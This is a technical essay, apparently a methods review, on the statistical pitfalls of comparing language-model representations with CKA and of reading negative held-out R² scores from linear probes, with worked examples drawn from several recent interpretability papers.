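Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) show how serious the distortion can be in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They ran 1,012 sentences in ten languages through 21 models and computed CKA between the languages within each model. All the scores fell between 0.58 and 0.73. OPT-6.7B, trained overwhelmingly on English text, scored 0.58, and Qwen3-8B, trained on 119 languages and dialects, scored only 0.63.

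CKA also failed to predict how well a model fine-tuned on English tasks would perform on those tasks in other languages. Its rank correlation with performance was 0.14, compared with 0.90 for a measure based on nearest neighbors. In several of the models, two components held 98% of the variance in the layers where languages seemed most mixed. A probe restricted to those two components could not tell the languages apart, but a probe on the remaining 2% of the variance, which CKA gives almost no weight, identified the language correctly 96–99% of the time.

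### Length, position and category

Averaging can make text length a dominant direction. Many studies represent a text by the mean of its activations over all tokens. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in some column and the others are near zero, the mean is about 100 for a text of 10 tokens and about 50 for a text of 20. The column's mean then varies with text length, as it does in every model with a massive first-token activation. Using only the last token avoids the averaging, but that token's position also depends on text length, and models encode position.

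For numerical properties like these, the test is to regress them out. Put the known properties of the inputs, such as token count, position and word frequency, in a matrix Z with one row per input and a column of ones. Then replace each model's activations X by what Z can't predict linearly:

X − Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX

CKA on these residuals measures how similar the two models' activations are after removing whatever varies linearly with those properties. If a property has a nonlinear effect, the regression needs extra columns, such as the reciprocal of the token count when activations are averaged over tokens. The number of columns has to be far smaller than the number of inputs, or the regression will also remove real structure.

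A high CKA on the residuals is good evidence that length isn't responsible for the original score. A low CKA is harder to interpret because some properties correlate with geography. Tokenizers split names from some languages into more pieces than names from others, so removing token count may also remove some geographic information.

Broad categories need a different test. Suppose a dataset contains cities, rivers, mountains, airports and universities. The differences between these five types take up four directions, each with 10% of the variance, and both models share them. The remaining 60% is spread evenly over 100 directions that are unrelated between the models. CKA is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0036) = 0.92, even though the differences between cities in one model are unrelated to those in the other. CKA would be zero if it were computed separately for each type, or after subtracting each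 type's average from its members. The same approach works for other groupings, such as countries.

*Dogs aren't Cars*, based on winning entries to a 2026 competition on representational alignment, reports this effect in image-recognition models. When the images covered many categories, the lowest-capacity models had the highest CKA. The proposed explanation is that weak models can represent little beyond the categories themselves. When the images were all of dogs, the models' disagreements about individual breeds became visible. A language model comparison can fail the same way whenever its inputs come from several sources.

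### A CKA of 0.9997 between English and French

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, report one of the highest CKA scores in the literature. Within Mistral-7B, the average CKA between English sentences and their translations is 0.9997 for both French and German. Mitra and Kumar conclude that the model represents the languages in nearly the same way.

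The score comes from an unusual procedure. CKA needs matching rows, so for each pair of sentences they kept only the tokens that occur in both, which would mostly be names, numbers and punctuation. They computed CKA separately for each pair with at least three such tokens, then averaged over the middle layers and finally over 442 pairs.

A high CKA means very little when it is computed from only three inputs. Three unrelated points in a space of thousands of dimensions tend to be about equally far from one another, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle, and any two such triangles have nearly the same shape. The formula for shuffled data also gives a chance level as high as 1, because the participation ratio of three inputs can be as high as 2, and 2 / (3 − 1) = 1.

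Comparing the sentences at tokens they share also raises the score. A token has the same initial vector in every sentence, so before the first layer the two matrices are identical and CKA is exactly 1. If the shared tokens include the marker at the start of each text, its massive activation would keep the score near 1 in later layers. CKA can therefore be high even if the model does not represent the sentences as having the same meaning.

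A simple control would be to pair each English sentence with a French sentence that is not its translation, keep the tokens they share, and compute CKA in the same way. If the score is still close to 1, it doesn't depend on the sentences being translations. Combining the shared tokens from all the sentences into one large matrix would also lower the chance level, though it would need a limit on frequent tokens such as commas.

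The paper also misstates which changes leave CKA unaffected. It describes CKA as invariant to any invertible linear transformation, but stretching model A in the four-place example was such a transformation, and it lowered CKA from 1 to 0.47. The paper also treats the shift caused by a common offset as an invertible linear transformation, but a shift isn't linear. The centering step makes CKA invariant to shifts, although the paper's list of limitations says it isn't.

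The paper's formula does not mention centering. If the computation also omitted it, the common offset alone could produce a score near 1. The paper's main result, that the average cosine similarity rises with text length, doesn't depend on this. In four models for computer code, the ratio of text lengths explained 52–75% of the variation in how close Python seemed to other programming languages.

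### Why untrained baselines disagree

A more general check is to compute the CKA between two untrained models, which measures how much similarity the text and the architecture produce without any learning. Random weights encode no geography, but the network still combines the tokens of its input. Texts that share many words therefore tend to get similar activations in any such network, and the activations of longer texts differ systematically from those of shorter ones.

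Published baselines from untrained models contradict each other, however. Usama and Chang found that untrained models are more alike than trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found the same by a huge margin. Parra found that trained models are more alike. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, used a measure other than CKA and found almost no similarity between untrained networks.

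| Study | Models | Inputs | Activations | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | 14 models, all pairs | 800 problems | Last token, layers not stated | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base | 24 pairs of concepts | Mean over tokens, middle layers | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Parra | GPT-2 small, different seeds | 243 sentences | Last token, blocks 4–11 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
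| Shang and colleagues, not CKA | 19 language models | Image captions | Mean over tokens | Near 0 | 0.73 |

The chance level probably accounts for most of the result from Cárdenas Piepereit. The 24 pairs contain 48 concepts. With 48 inputs, two unrelated models with a participation ratio of about 210 would have a CKA of 0.81. Untrained models of this size could well have a participation ratio that high. The two untrained models also shared almost no nearest neighbors, with an overlap of 0.05 to 0.06.

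The trained models' score is uninformative for a different reason. A participation ratio can't be less than 1, so with 48 inputs the average CKA over random pairings is at least 1/47, or 0.021. The trained models scored below that, at 0.014. This would be expected if a few extreme values dominate one model and the other doesn't share them, as in the theorem by Davari and colleagues. Cárdenas Piepereit also attributes the score to a few columns with very large values. The trained models' neighbor overlap was 0.18 to 0.30, so they had something in common that CKA didn't detect.

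In Parra's study, correcting for chance strengthens the case that training increases similarity. The untrained models had participation ratios between about 62 and 83. With 243 sentences, their chance-level CKA is about 0.3, and their debiased CKA would be roughly 0.5. The models trained on stories had participation ratios of up to 26, so their CKA would fall only from 0.90 to about 0.89. The main weakness is that the untrained figure comes from a single pair of networks.

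The same study contains a real case of high CKA on English sentences between models that had not learned English. Parra also trained models on machine code written out as text, which contains only 1% of the words in the test sentences. On those sentences, machine-code models from different seeds had a CKA of 0.86, close to the 0.90 of the story-trained models. The machine-code models' activations had only about three effective dimensions.

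Tang and colleagues also found that training increases similarity. They kept the architectures of seven models but replaced all the weights with random ones. On 200 questions, most pairs of random models scored much lower than the corresponding trained pairs, which stayed above 0.5 even after correction for bias. So architecture and bias alone can't explain the trained pairs' high scores, though a few random pairs were still fairly similar.

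Shang and colleagues took the difference between a model's activations for two inputs and measured whether the difference for the same inputs points in the same direction in another model. To make the models comparable, they first reduced the activations to the same number of dimensions and whitened them, which rescales every direction to equal variance. They then fitted a rotation from one model to the other on some inputs and took their measurements on different ones.

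Whitening stops one large direction from dominating the score, and the separate test inputs prevent the rotation from fitting noise. These two steps likely explain why untrained networks scored near zero. In the same study, a control measure sensitive to the models' average activations stayed between 0.87 and 0.96 even for untrained networks. But whitening gives tiny directions as much weight as large ones, so a score of 0.73 on the whitened measure isn't comparable to a CKA of 0.73.

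Scores for trained models vary just as much with the set-up. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a LessWrong post, reports an average debiased CKA of 0.05 to 0.11 between small models from different families, and about 0.2 for the best pairs of layers. Tang and colleagues' corrected average for different families was 0.646. An untrained baseline is therefore informative only if it uses the same inputs, token positions, layers and bias correction as the trained score.

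### Usama and Chang's figures

This matters most for Usama and Chang, who conclude that training makes models less alike because CKA is 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. Elsewhere in the same paper, the CKA of trained models is much higher. It is 0.944 in the middle layers and between 0.83 and 0.90 when they group the problems by difficulty. By those figures, the untrained models are no more alike than the trained ones.

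The choice of layers could explain most of the difference. For each model, Usama and Chang found the first layer at which a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 up to that layer and 0.274 after it. If 0.612 is the average over all layers, it matches the weighted average of these two numbers with about 56% of layers in the first group. But they also report 0.917 for "deep layers", which doesn't fit this explanation.

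Sample size explains less of the difference. Each difficulty group has about 200 problems, while the overall figure uses 800. With a participation ratio of 50, going from 800 problems to 200 would raise a CKA of 0.61 to about 0.67, well short of 0.83. Usama and Chang also checked smaller random subsets and found their results stable.

Differences between the benchmarks probably also contribute to the high CKA. The 800 problems come in equal numbers from four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, science questions, common misconceptions and the completion of everyday scenes. Problems from different benchmarks differ in length, vocabulary and format, and these differences would show up even in an untrained network's representations. A baseline within each benchmark would show how much of the 0.864 comes from differences between benchmarks.

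The finding that models are more alike on problems they fail also depends on the benchmark. CKA was 0.110 higher for hard problems than for easy ones in the science questions, but 0.122 lower in mathematics. For scene completion the difference was 0.007. Usama and Chang suggest that attention is more diffuse on hard problems and that this makes the models' activations more alike. In six models, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value, but Usama and Chang did not test whether this causes the higher CKA.

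The paper's probe results have the same weakness. Probes transferred from one model to another beat a constant guess in 78 of 91 pairs of models. A probe that recognizes only the benchmark could also beat a constant guess if most models do worse on one benchmark than another. The paper also doesn't describe a way to translate activations between models, although the models differ in width and a probe's weights fit only the width it was trained on.

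Removing the probe's directions changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another, and the higher figure is more reliable. The 1.5% comes from the only five problems that all 14 models solved, so it represents about one changed answer in 70. The 5.5% is an average over eight models, each tested on 60 to 100 problems that it had solved and that at least ten of the 14 models had solved.

Even so, these are the easiest problems in the set, where a model's answer may stay the same despite considerable interference. Removing the same directions on problems that a model barely solves would be a more demanding test. The paper also doesn't report how many answers change when random directions are removed. Without that comparison, the 5.5% could be a small effect specific to these directions or the result of disturbing the model in any way.

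## Reading a negative held-out R²

CKA can be high even when two models have nothing relevant in common. Probes can instead miss a property that the activations contain, and held-out R² can then fall far below zero. A negative score means only that predicting the mean value of the test items every time would have been more accurate.

Three quantities determine the score. Let r be the correlation between the predictions and the true values on the test items. Let k be the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true values, and let b be the gap between their averages, in standard deviations of the true values. Then

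R² = r² − (k − r)² − b²

The term (k − r)² lowers R² when predictions vary too much or too little, and b² lowers it when predictions are too high or too low on average. Either term can make R² negative even when the correlation is high.

| Case | r | k | b | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to unrelated labels, 200 items and 100 features | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Predictions 2.5 times too far from the mean | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.25 |
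| Probe reading a reversed axis | −1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Constant guess 60 degrees off, in a region with a spread of 20 | – | 0 | 3 | −9 |

Differences between scores also become hard to interpret below zero. In the first version of Barenholtz's paper, a probe predicted city temperatures from word vectors with an R² of 0.47. Removing 105 of the 300 dimensions, chosen for their link to words about geography, climate, economics and culture, lowered the R² to −0.83. That drop of 1.30 is almost three times the original R². The part below zero measures how poorly the new probe predicted, which depends on the ridge penalty as well as on the information removed.

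### Overfitting

A probe with many weights and few training items fits accidents of the training set, and its predictions on new items then vary without tracking anything. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the exact expected error of unpenalized least squares when the features are independent and have equal variance. If the labels have nothing to do with the features, their result gives an expected R² of about

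−p / (n − p − 1)

for n training items and p features. With 200 items and 100 features, that is −100 / 99, or −1.0. With 190 features it is −21, and when p is within one of n the expected error is infinite.

Beyond that point, many sets of weights fit the training items perfectly. If the probe uses the smallest of these, the expected score is −n / (p − n − 1), which rises toward zero as p grows. For 200 items and 4,096 features, it is −0.05. A researcher who compresses the activations to 200 principal components to make the regression more stable could therefore make the score much worse.

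The same theorem shows how much information the features can carry even when the score is low. With 200 items and 100 features, the expected held-out R² is about zero if the features linearly explain half of the variance in elevation, and −0.34 if they explain a third.

A strong ridge penalty prevents most of this. As λ grows, the weights shrink and the predictions approach the mean of the training labels. Belkin and colleagues cite concurrent work by Hastie and colleagues in which the peak near p = n disappears when λ is optimal. For an unrelated property, the best λ is as large as possible, and the score ends up close to zero, usually slightly negative because the training and test means differ. With 80 training items and 20 test items, guessing the training mean scores about −0.07 on average. If a ridge probe scores −2 or −3 on a random split, overfitting is probably not the main cause,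 unless the researcher tried only small values of λ.

### Wrong offsets and unfamiliar coordinates

Predictions can correlate perfectly with the true values and still have a negative R². If they are always 2.5 times as far from the mean as they should be, each error is 1.5 times the true deviation, and R² is 1 − 1.5² = −1.25. Dividing the predicted deviations by 2.5 would raise R² to 1. This scaling error can arise when a researcher normalizes the training and test activations differently.

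A missing intercept produces a wrong offset. Suppose the logarithm of city population averages 15, with a standard deviation of 1. The probe then has to produce the 15 from the activations alone. If its predictions are 10% too low on average, they are off by 1.5 standard deviations, which lowers R² by 2.25. This affects latitude less because its mean is not many times larger than its standard deviation.

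Holding out whole groups also makes a wrong offset likely. Suppose a longitude probe is trained without any places from one region, where longitudes have a standard deviation of 20 degrees. If the probe predicts a constant that is 60 degrees from the region's mean, its mean squared error is 60² + 20² = 4,000. Predicting the region's own mean would give an error of 400, so the probe's R² is −9. Even a probe that predicts the differences in longitude within the region perfectly would have an R² of −8 if all its predictions were off by the same 60 degrees.

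Finally, a probe trained on one model need not work on another, because the two models may use their axes differently. In the four-place example, reversing the sign of model A's north–south column doesn't change what the model represents. But a probe trained before the change would put Vancouver in the south and Lima in the north, giving an R² of −3.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found a similar effect in nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. McCann used a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy to rebuild the activations of another, and scored the result by explained variance, which is R² applied to the rebuilt activations. According to *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post about the same work, the average score between copies ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. McCann then fitted a single rotation to bring the two copies'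 activations as close together as possible, and the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

This is good evidence that the negative scores came from the coordinates. It is weaker evidence that the copies share the same features, because random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98.

The simplest remedy for a probe is to refit it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) contains a short proof that every linear predictor on the original activations has a counterpart on the rotated activations with identical outputs. The same holds for ridge regression, since a rotation doesn't change the size of the weights.

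Refitting can also show whether information has disappeared or only moved. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read an object's position from the activations of a robot-control model. They then applied the probes to scenes with changed lighting, camera angles or layouts. The median R² fell to −1.32 for the activations that combine images and language and to −3.33 for those that produce the robot's actions. Probes refitted on the changed scenes did much better in most cases, so much of the information was still there. The probes had no ridge penalty, so the difference between the two medians may partly reflect how each probe overfits.

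### Shuffled labels

A common control is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual version, which permutes the training labels and leaves the activations and test labels unchanged. The resulting score shows how the fitting procedure performs when the training labels are not matched to their activations. It should be near zero with a well-chosen ridge penalty, and about −1 with 200 items, 100 features and no penalty.

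A score near or below zero is evidence against some kinds of leakage from the test set. One kind is picking the best layer by its test score, which will give a score above chance even when the labels are shuffled. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer in one case reached 0.622. If the scores of 0.71 to 0.77 with the true labels also come from the best layers, 0.622 is a fairer baseline than 0.488.

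But shuffling doesn't detect leakage through related items, because it breaks the link between their labels. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that probed BERT for whether one word names a broader category than another. The probe was more than 90% accurate when it had seen one word of each test pair in training, and less than 60% accurate when it had seen neither. Shuffling the labels of individual pairs would have given chance accuracy in both conditions, so only a split in which training and test pairs share no words reveals the leakage.

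As with the permutation null for CKA, the shuffle should usually keep grouped items together. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for probes that track a quantity through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It gives each sequence the complete list of labels from another sequence. This preserves whatever a probe can learn from position alone, and the control scores match those of a baseline that uses only position.

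Even a perfectly run shuffle doesn't show what the real score depends on. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports R² values near 1 for real answers and near 0 for shuffled ones, and rightly concludes that the scores aren't random artifacts. The medical paper goes further, concluding that its probe detects correctness and "not spurious structure in the hidden states". But if the models do worse on some medical topics than others, a probe that detects only the topic could still predict correctness, and shuffling would destroy that relationship too. Similarly, a probe would fail on shuffled coordinates whether it picks up only the average location of each country or a detailed map.

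### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a more demanding control, which a probe can pass by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang trained a probe on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these labels, so the probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its label.

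A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents more about grammar than the linear probe found.

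Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). The first layer may score well partly because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Shuffling labels separately for each occurrence would have given a very different control. "Dog" would be a verb in one sentence and an adjective in the next, and no probe could predict its label in a new sentence, so even a probe that memorizes very well would have near-chance accuracy.

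Later papers often blur this distinction. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports a control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang, but assigns a random answer, A to D, to each question in a visual benchmark. If each question appears only once, a probe can't apply anything it has memorized to the test questions. The random answers are also equally likely, whereas 71 of the 191 real answers are A. A probe that always guessed A would score 37% on the real task and about 25% on the control, so it would have a selectivity of 12 points without using any information about the questions. Permuting the real answers would have avoided this problem. It doesn't overturn the paper's main result, because the probes at its main position have a selectivity above 25 points.

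*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) extends selectivity to regression. It subtracts the real probe's squared error from that of a probe trained on shuffled labels, then divides by the shuffled probe's error. Overfitting in the shuffled probe can inflate this number. If the shuffled probe has an R² of −1 and the real one has an R² of 0, selectivity is 0.5, although the real probe predicts no better than the mean. The paper uses selectivity above 0.5 as an example of a model exploiting genuine patterns.

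For place coordinates, a researcher could use countries instead of words, assigning each country a random point on the globe and training the probe to predict that point for every place in the country. A high score on new places in the same countries would show that the probe can learn an arbitrary mapping from countries to locations. Much of its score on the true coordinates might then come from learning such a mapping.

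### Unrelated targets

Another control is to probe for properties that the activations shouldn't contain. The first version of Barenholtz's paper did this for 100 cities, using static embeddings from GloVe and Word2Vec. The probes predicted latitude and longitude well. With GloVe, R² was −0.02 for elevation, −2.58 for GDP per capita and −2.96 for population. With Word2Vec, the three values were 0.14, −0.97 and −1.77. Barenholtz took the contrast as evidence that the probes don't extract arbitrary facts about the world, but noted that the failures don't prove the information is absent.

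A property missing from the representation should score near zero with a ridge penalty, so its absence doesn't explain the strongly negative scores. The probes had 80 training cities and 300 features. By the formula for independent features, even an unpenalized fit to unrelated labels would score only about −0.37, and the penalties went up to 1,000. A problem with the intercept would fit the pattern better. The two targets that failed badly, GDP and population, were on a logarithmic scale, where the mean is many times the standard deviation. The final version of the paper omits the analysis of cities and specifies that all its results fit an intercept. It also cites earlier work that had decoded GDP and population from word vectors. However, the first version's equation includes an intercept, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

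GloVe's score of −0.02 for elevation is about what a constant prediction would get with 20 test cities, so the probe found nothing useful. But elevation is very skewed. If 19 test cities were at sea level and one at 3,600 meters, the high city would account for 95% of the denominator of R², and the score would mostly measure the probe's error on that one city.

An unrelated target is a fair comparison only if it matches the property of interest in sample size, skew and group structure. Group structure matters most for places. Latitude and longitude differ mainly between countries, while elevation and city population vary a lot within them. A probe that decodes only the country would predict coordinates well and elevation poorly, so this pattern isn't evidence of a detailed map. The random points assigned to countries in the control task would be a better comparison because they have the same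 group structure as the coordinates.

### Holding out continents and periods

The final version of Barenholtz's paper includes a much harder test on Gurnee and Tegmark's data on places and historical figures. For places, it trains each probe on four continents and tests it on the fifth. For figures, it divides the years of death into five periods with about equal numbers of people and holds out one period at a time. The paper fixes the layer in advance at 60% of the model's depth, so the held-out groups can't influence the choice. It computes R² once over the combined predictions for all five groups.

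| R² on held-out groups | GloVe | Word2Vec | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude, continents | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Longitude, continents | −0.89 | −0.94 | −0.74 | −0.64 |
| Year of death, periods | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

On random splits, all of these representations score well above zero. Combining the groups before computing R² is sensible, because the denominator would be tiny if R² were computed within one continent. With the Americas held out, the GloVe probe's median longitude error was 142 degrees. If longitudes in the Americas had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a 142-degree error for every place there would give an R² of about −50.

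Zero is still the wrong baseline after the groups are combined, because a constant guess has to come from the other four continents and is therefore systematically wrong. If the centers of Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania in this dataset lie near longitudes 18, −85, 90, 12 and 145, a constant guess would score about −0.7 for longitude, given the numbers of places that Barenholtz reports. It would also miss the Americas by about 143 degrees, almost exactly the GloVe probe's median error. A similar estimate for latitude gives about −0.3. By these rough figures, the language models do slightly better than a constant guess or no better, and the word vectors do somewhat worse.

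These results count against the idea that the probes found a single longitude axis that works everywhere, because such an axis would have given roughly correct predictions for the held-out continent. Such an axis could still exist. A ridge probe relies more on high-variance directions, since those need only small weights, so it may use regional cues that separate the four training continents instead of a weaker axis that would extend to the fifth. Longitude also wraps around. Pythia's median error for Oceania is 181 degrees, but two places can be at most 180 degrees of longitude apart, so the test must treat places just across the date line from each other as almost 360 degrees apart.

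The results for death years are more favorable to the language models. Both score above zero, so something transfers to periods absent from the probe's training. But three of the five periods lie between others, so the probe only has to interpolate for them. It has to extrapolate for deaths up to 1150 and after 1814, where Llama-2's median errors are 509 and 337 years, compared with 97 to 133 in the middle periods.

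The word vectors may transfer some information despite their negative scores. With five periods of equal size, the mean of the other four is 1.25 times as far from the held-out period's mean as the overall mean is. Always predicting the mean of the other four therefore scores −0.56 times the share of variance that lies between periods. If that share is 80%, this constant prediction scores −0.45, well below the word vectors' −0.11 and −0.16.

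A similar ambiguity affects work on language learners. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict a writer's proficiency from the activations of seven embedding models, using nine collections of texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, average agreement with human ratings was 0.587 on a random split and 0.379 when they held out a whole collection.

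They conclude that the probes had learned features of the collections rather than proficiency in general. That is probably right in part, but the collections also differ in level. In the Italian one, only 2 of 806 texts are above the lower intermediate level, while in one English collection only 1 of 488 is below it. A simple baseline that used only text, sentence and word length also scored lower, falling from about 0.45 to 0.34. So roughly half of the probes' drop could come from the change in test conditions.

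### What to report with the score

The most useful number to report with any held-out R² is the score of a constant predictor on the same split. That score is close to zero for a large random split, about −0.07 for 20 test cities, and perhaps −0.7 for longitude with whole continents held out. Without it, a reader can't tell whether an R² of −0.64 is a poor result or slightly better than predicting a constant.

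Studies should report the correlation between predicted and true values alongside R², as well as the offset and scale of the predictions. A correlation of 0.9 with an R² of −2 suggests a calibration problem, whereas a correlation near zero suggests that the probe extracted little information about the target. When a study uses several folds, it should compute the correlation within each fold. If the folds are pooled, even a probe that predicts only the training mean can have a strong negative correlation with the truth, because leaving out a group with high values lowers that mean. When a study leaves out one item at a time, this correlation is exactly −1.

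The spread over random splits matters most when the test set is small. Barenholtz repeated the 100-city analysis with ten splits for latitude, longitude and temperature, and the scores were stable. The same check for GDP and population would have helped show whether their scores of −2.58 and −2.96 were typical.

Papers should also give the values before any clipping. Ruiz and colleagues keep their plots readable by setting scores below −1 to −1, but they mark the affected points and report the true medians in the text. Clipping does more harm when done before averaging. Scores of 0.6 and −5 on two splits average −2.2, but −0.2 if they are first clipped at −1. A median with the full range is more informative than either average. Clipping also distorts comparisons between models' probe profiles.

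A researcher who wants to treat a failed probe as evidence that a property is absent from the activations has to show that the probe could have detected it. One way is to standardize the property, multiply it by a small number, and add it to every activation along one random direction, in both the training and the test set. The researcher then refits the probe with larger and larger multipliers until R² is clearly positive. If the probe detects a planted signal that accounts for 0.1% of the variance but can't detect elevation, the activations probably contain no linear signal for elevation of comparable strength. They could still represent elevation nonlinearly, or in a direction where other information obscures it.

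In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) describes a probe that failed because it lacked this kind of sensitivity. Sion gave Gemma 4 31B a written description of a network with two possible routes and tested whether the model represents the route it doesn't choose. The probe had to pick the second stop on that route from six candidates, in two versions of each network. It was right on both versions in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% expected from random guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice.

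Later checks showed that the probe's way of representing the candidates couldn't reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so the earlier failure was weak evidence about the model. In a follow-up, Sion used a revised probe that passed its positive controls. Its accuracy was 52.1%, where chance was 50% (p = 0.18). This is better evidence against a strong signal at the positions tested, but Sion doesn't treat it as proof that the model doesn't represent the other route.

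## Comparing probe profiles between models

In the opening case, probes for latitude, longitude and population work well in both models, and probes for elevation work badly. This match is weak evidence that the models share a representation, because it covers only four properties. Two unrelated models would rank four properties in the same order one time in 24 by chance, and the results for latitude and longitude are hardly independent. Testing more properties would make a chance match less likely, but two models tend to have similar profiles even when they have little else in common. The reasons for this differ between the three kinds of profile.

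### Profiles by target

Some properties are easier than others to read from any representation of text. Writers mention a city's country, which narrows down its longitude, far more often than its elevation, so probes on most text representations will predict longitude better than elevation.

Suppose each model's score on a target is the sum of a common part, which reflects how easy the target is for any text representation, and independent noise, which covers everything peculiar to that model. If the noise has the same variance in both models, their profiles have an expected correlation of

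Var(common) / (Var(common) + Var(noise))

With a common variance of 0.04 and a noise variance of 0.005, the correlation between the two models' probe profiles is 0.04 / 0.045 = 0.89. The corresponding standard deviations, in units of R², are 0.2 for the difference in difficulty between targets and about 0.07 for each model's departure from the common pattern. In this example, everything the two models share is also present in other text representations.

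The correlation also depends on which targets the researcher picks. If the targets are all about equally difficult, so that the common variance is only 0.005, the same two models correlate at 0.5. Adding a few targets that no one could infer from text raises the correlation again.

Barenholtz measured how well probes order places by latitude and longitude within continents and within countries, and how well they order historical figures by year of death within centuries and within decades. These six scores form a profile for each representation. The profiles of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B correlate at 0.98, but Pythia's profile correlates at 0.99 with that of GloVe, a set of static embeddings in which a name is represented only by the average of its word vectors. Six overlapping scores are too few to distinguish 0.98 from 0.99, but the GloVe result shows that a correlation of 0.98 between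 two language models need not reflect anything specific to language models.

The same problem affects tables of how well probes transfer between datasets. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports 40-by-40 tables of transfer accuracy between datasets that each test one grammatical phenomenon. In all the models, accuracy correlates with surface similarities between the datasets, such as the proportion of words they share. Two models' tables would therefore resemble each other partly because both models were tested on the same datasets. Probes still succeed after the researchers regress out these similarities, so the probes do detect grammaticality, and the similarities are a problem only when comparing tables between models.

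### A single bad score

Held-out R² has no lower limit, so one target on which both probes fail badly can determine the whole comparison.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −5 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −4 |

The models' profiles correlate at −1 on the first four targets. Adding the fifth target, where the models score −5 and −4, raises the correlation to +0.99, but those two scores may result only from overfitting or a wrong offset in the probes.

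Rank correlation across all five targets, which uses only the order of the scores, is 0. Setting negative scores to zero before computing the ordinary correlation gives 0.12. Both results are above −1 because both methods still count the shared failure as some agreement, but neither makes the models look nearly identical. Researchers should also report the correlation without the most extreme target.

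This can easily happen with real scores. In the first version of Barenholtz's paper, the GloVe and Word2Vec profiles over elevation, GDP per capita and population correlate at 0.95, although only one of the six scores is positive, at 0.14.

### Profiles by layer

A probe's score usually changes slowly from one layer to the next, because each layer only adds to the activations it receives. Many probes' scores also rise with depth, and any two rising curves correlate. If a probe's score rises steadily to the last layer in one model but stops rising halfway through the other, the two curves still correlate at 0.89, even though the models process their input in substantially different ways.

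A profile over 32 layers also contains far fewer than 32 independent points. If ρ is the correlation between neighboring layers within each profile, a standard approximation for the effective number of points is

n(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

With 32 layers and ρ = 0.9, the effective number of independent observations is about 3.4. A significance test that treats the layers as 32 independent observations will therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

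Patterns of CKA between the layers of a single model have the same weakness. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained 14-layer models from three random seeds under each of four training regimes. They computed CKA between every pair of layers in each model, which gives 91 values per model, and correlated these values between seeds. The average correlations were between 0.993 and 0.996.

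Cheng and colleagues conclude that the organization of the layers is stable across seeds, and the small differences between the CKA values, 0.01 to 0.02 on average, support this. The correlations add little evidence because neighboring layers are more similar than distant ones in almost any deep network. If CKA fell by a constant amount for every layer of separation in one 14-layer model and by 10% per layer in another, their patterns would also correlate at 0.99. The correlation between seeds would be more informative if it were compared with the correlation between models from different training regimes.

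Reducing each curve to a single number can also make models look alike. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* uses the center of mass, the average layer index weighted by accuracy. A probe that chooses between two answers rarely scores below 50%, so every layer gets considerable weight. With depth scaled from 0 to 1, the center of mass is 0.56 if accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 100%, and 0.44 if it falls steadily from 100% to 50%. Subtracting chance accuracy first moves these values to 0.67 and 0.33.

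A researcher can check whether similar curves are evidence of a shared representation by comparing curves for different properties. If model A's latitude curve correlates as highly with model B's population curve as with model B's latitude curve, the similarity comes from the general shape of such curves.

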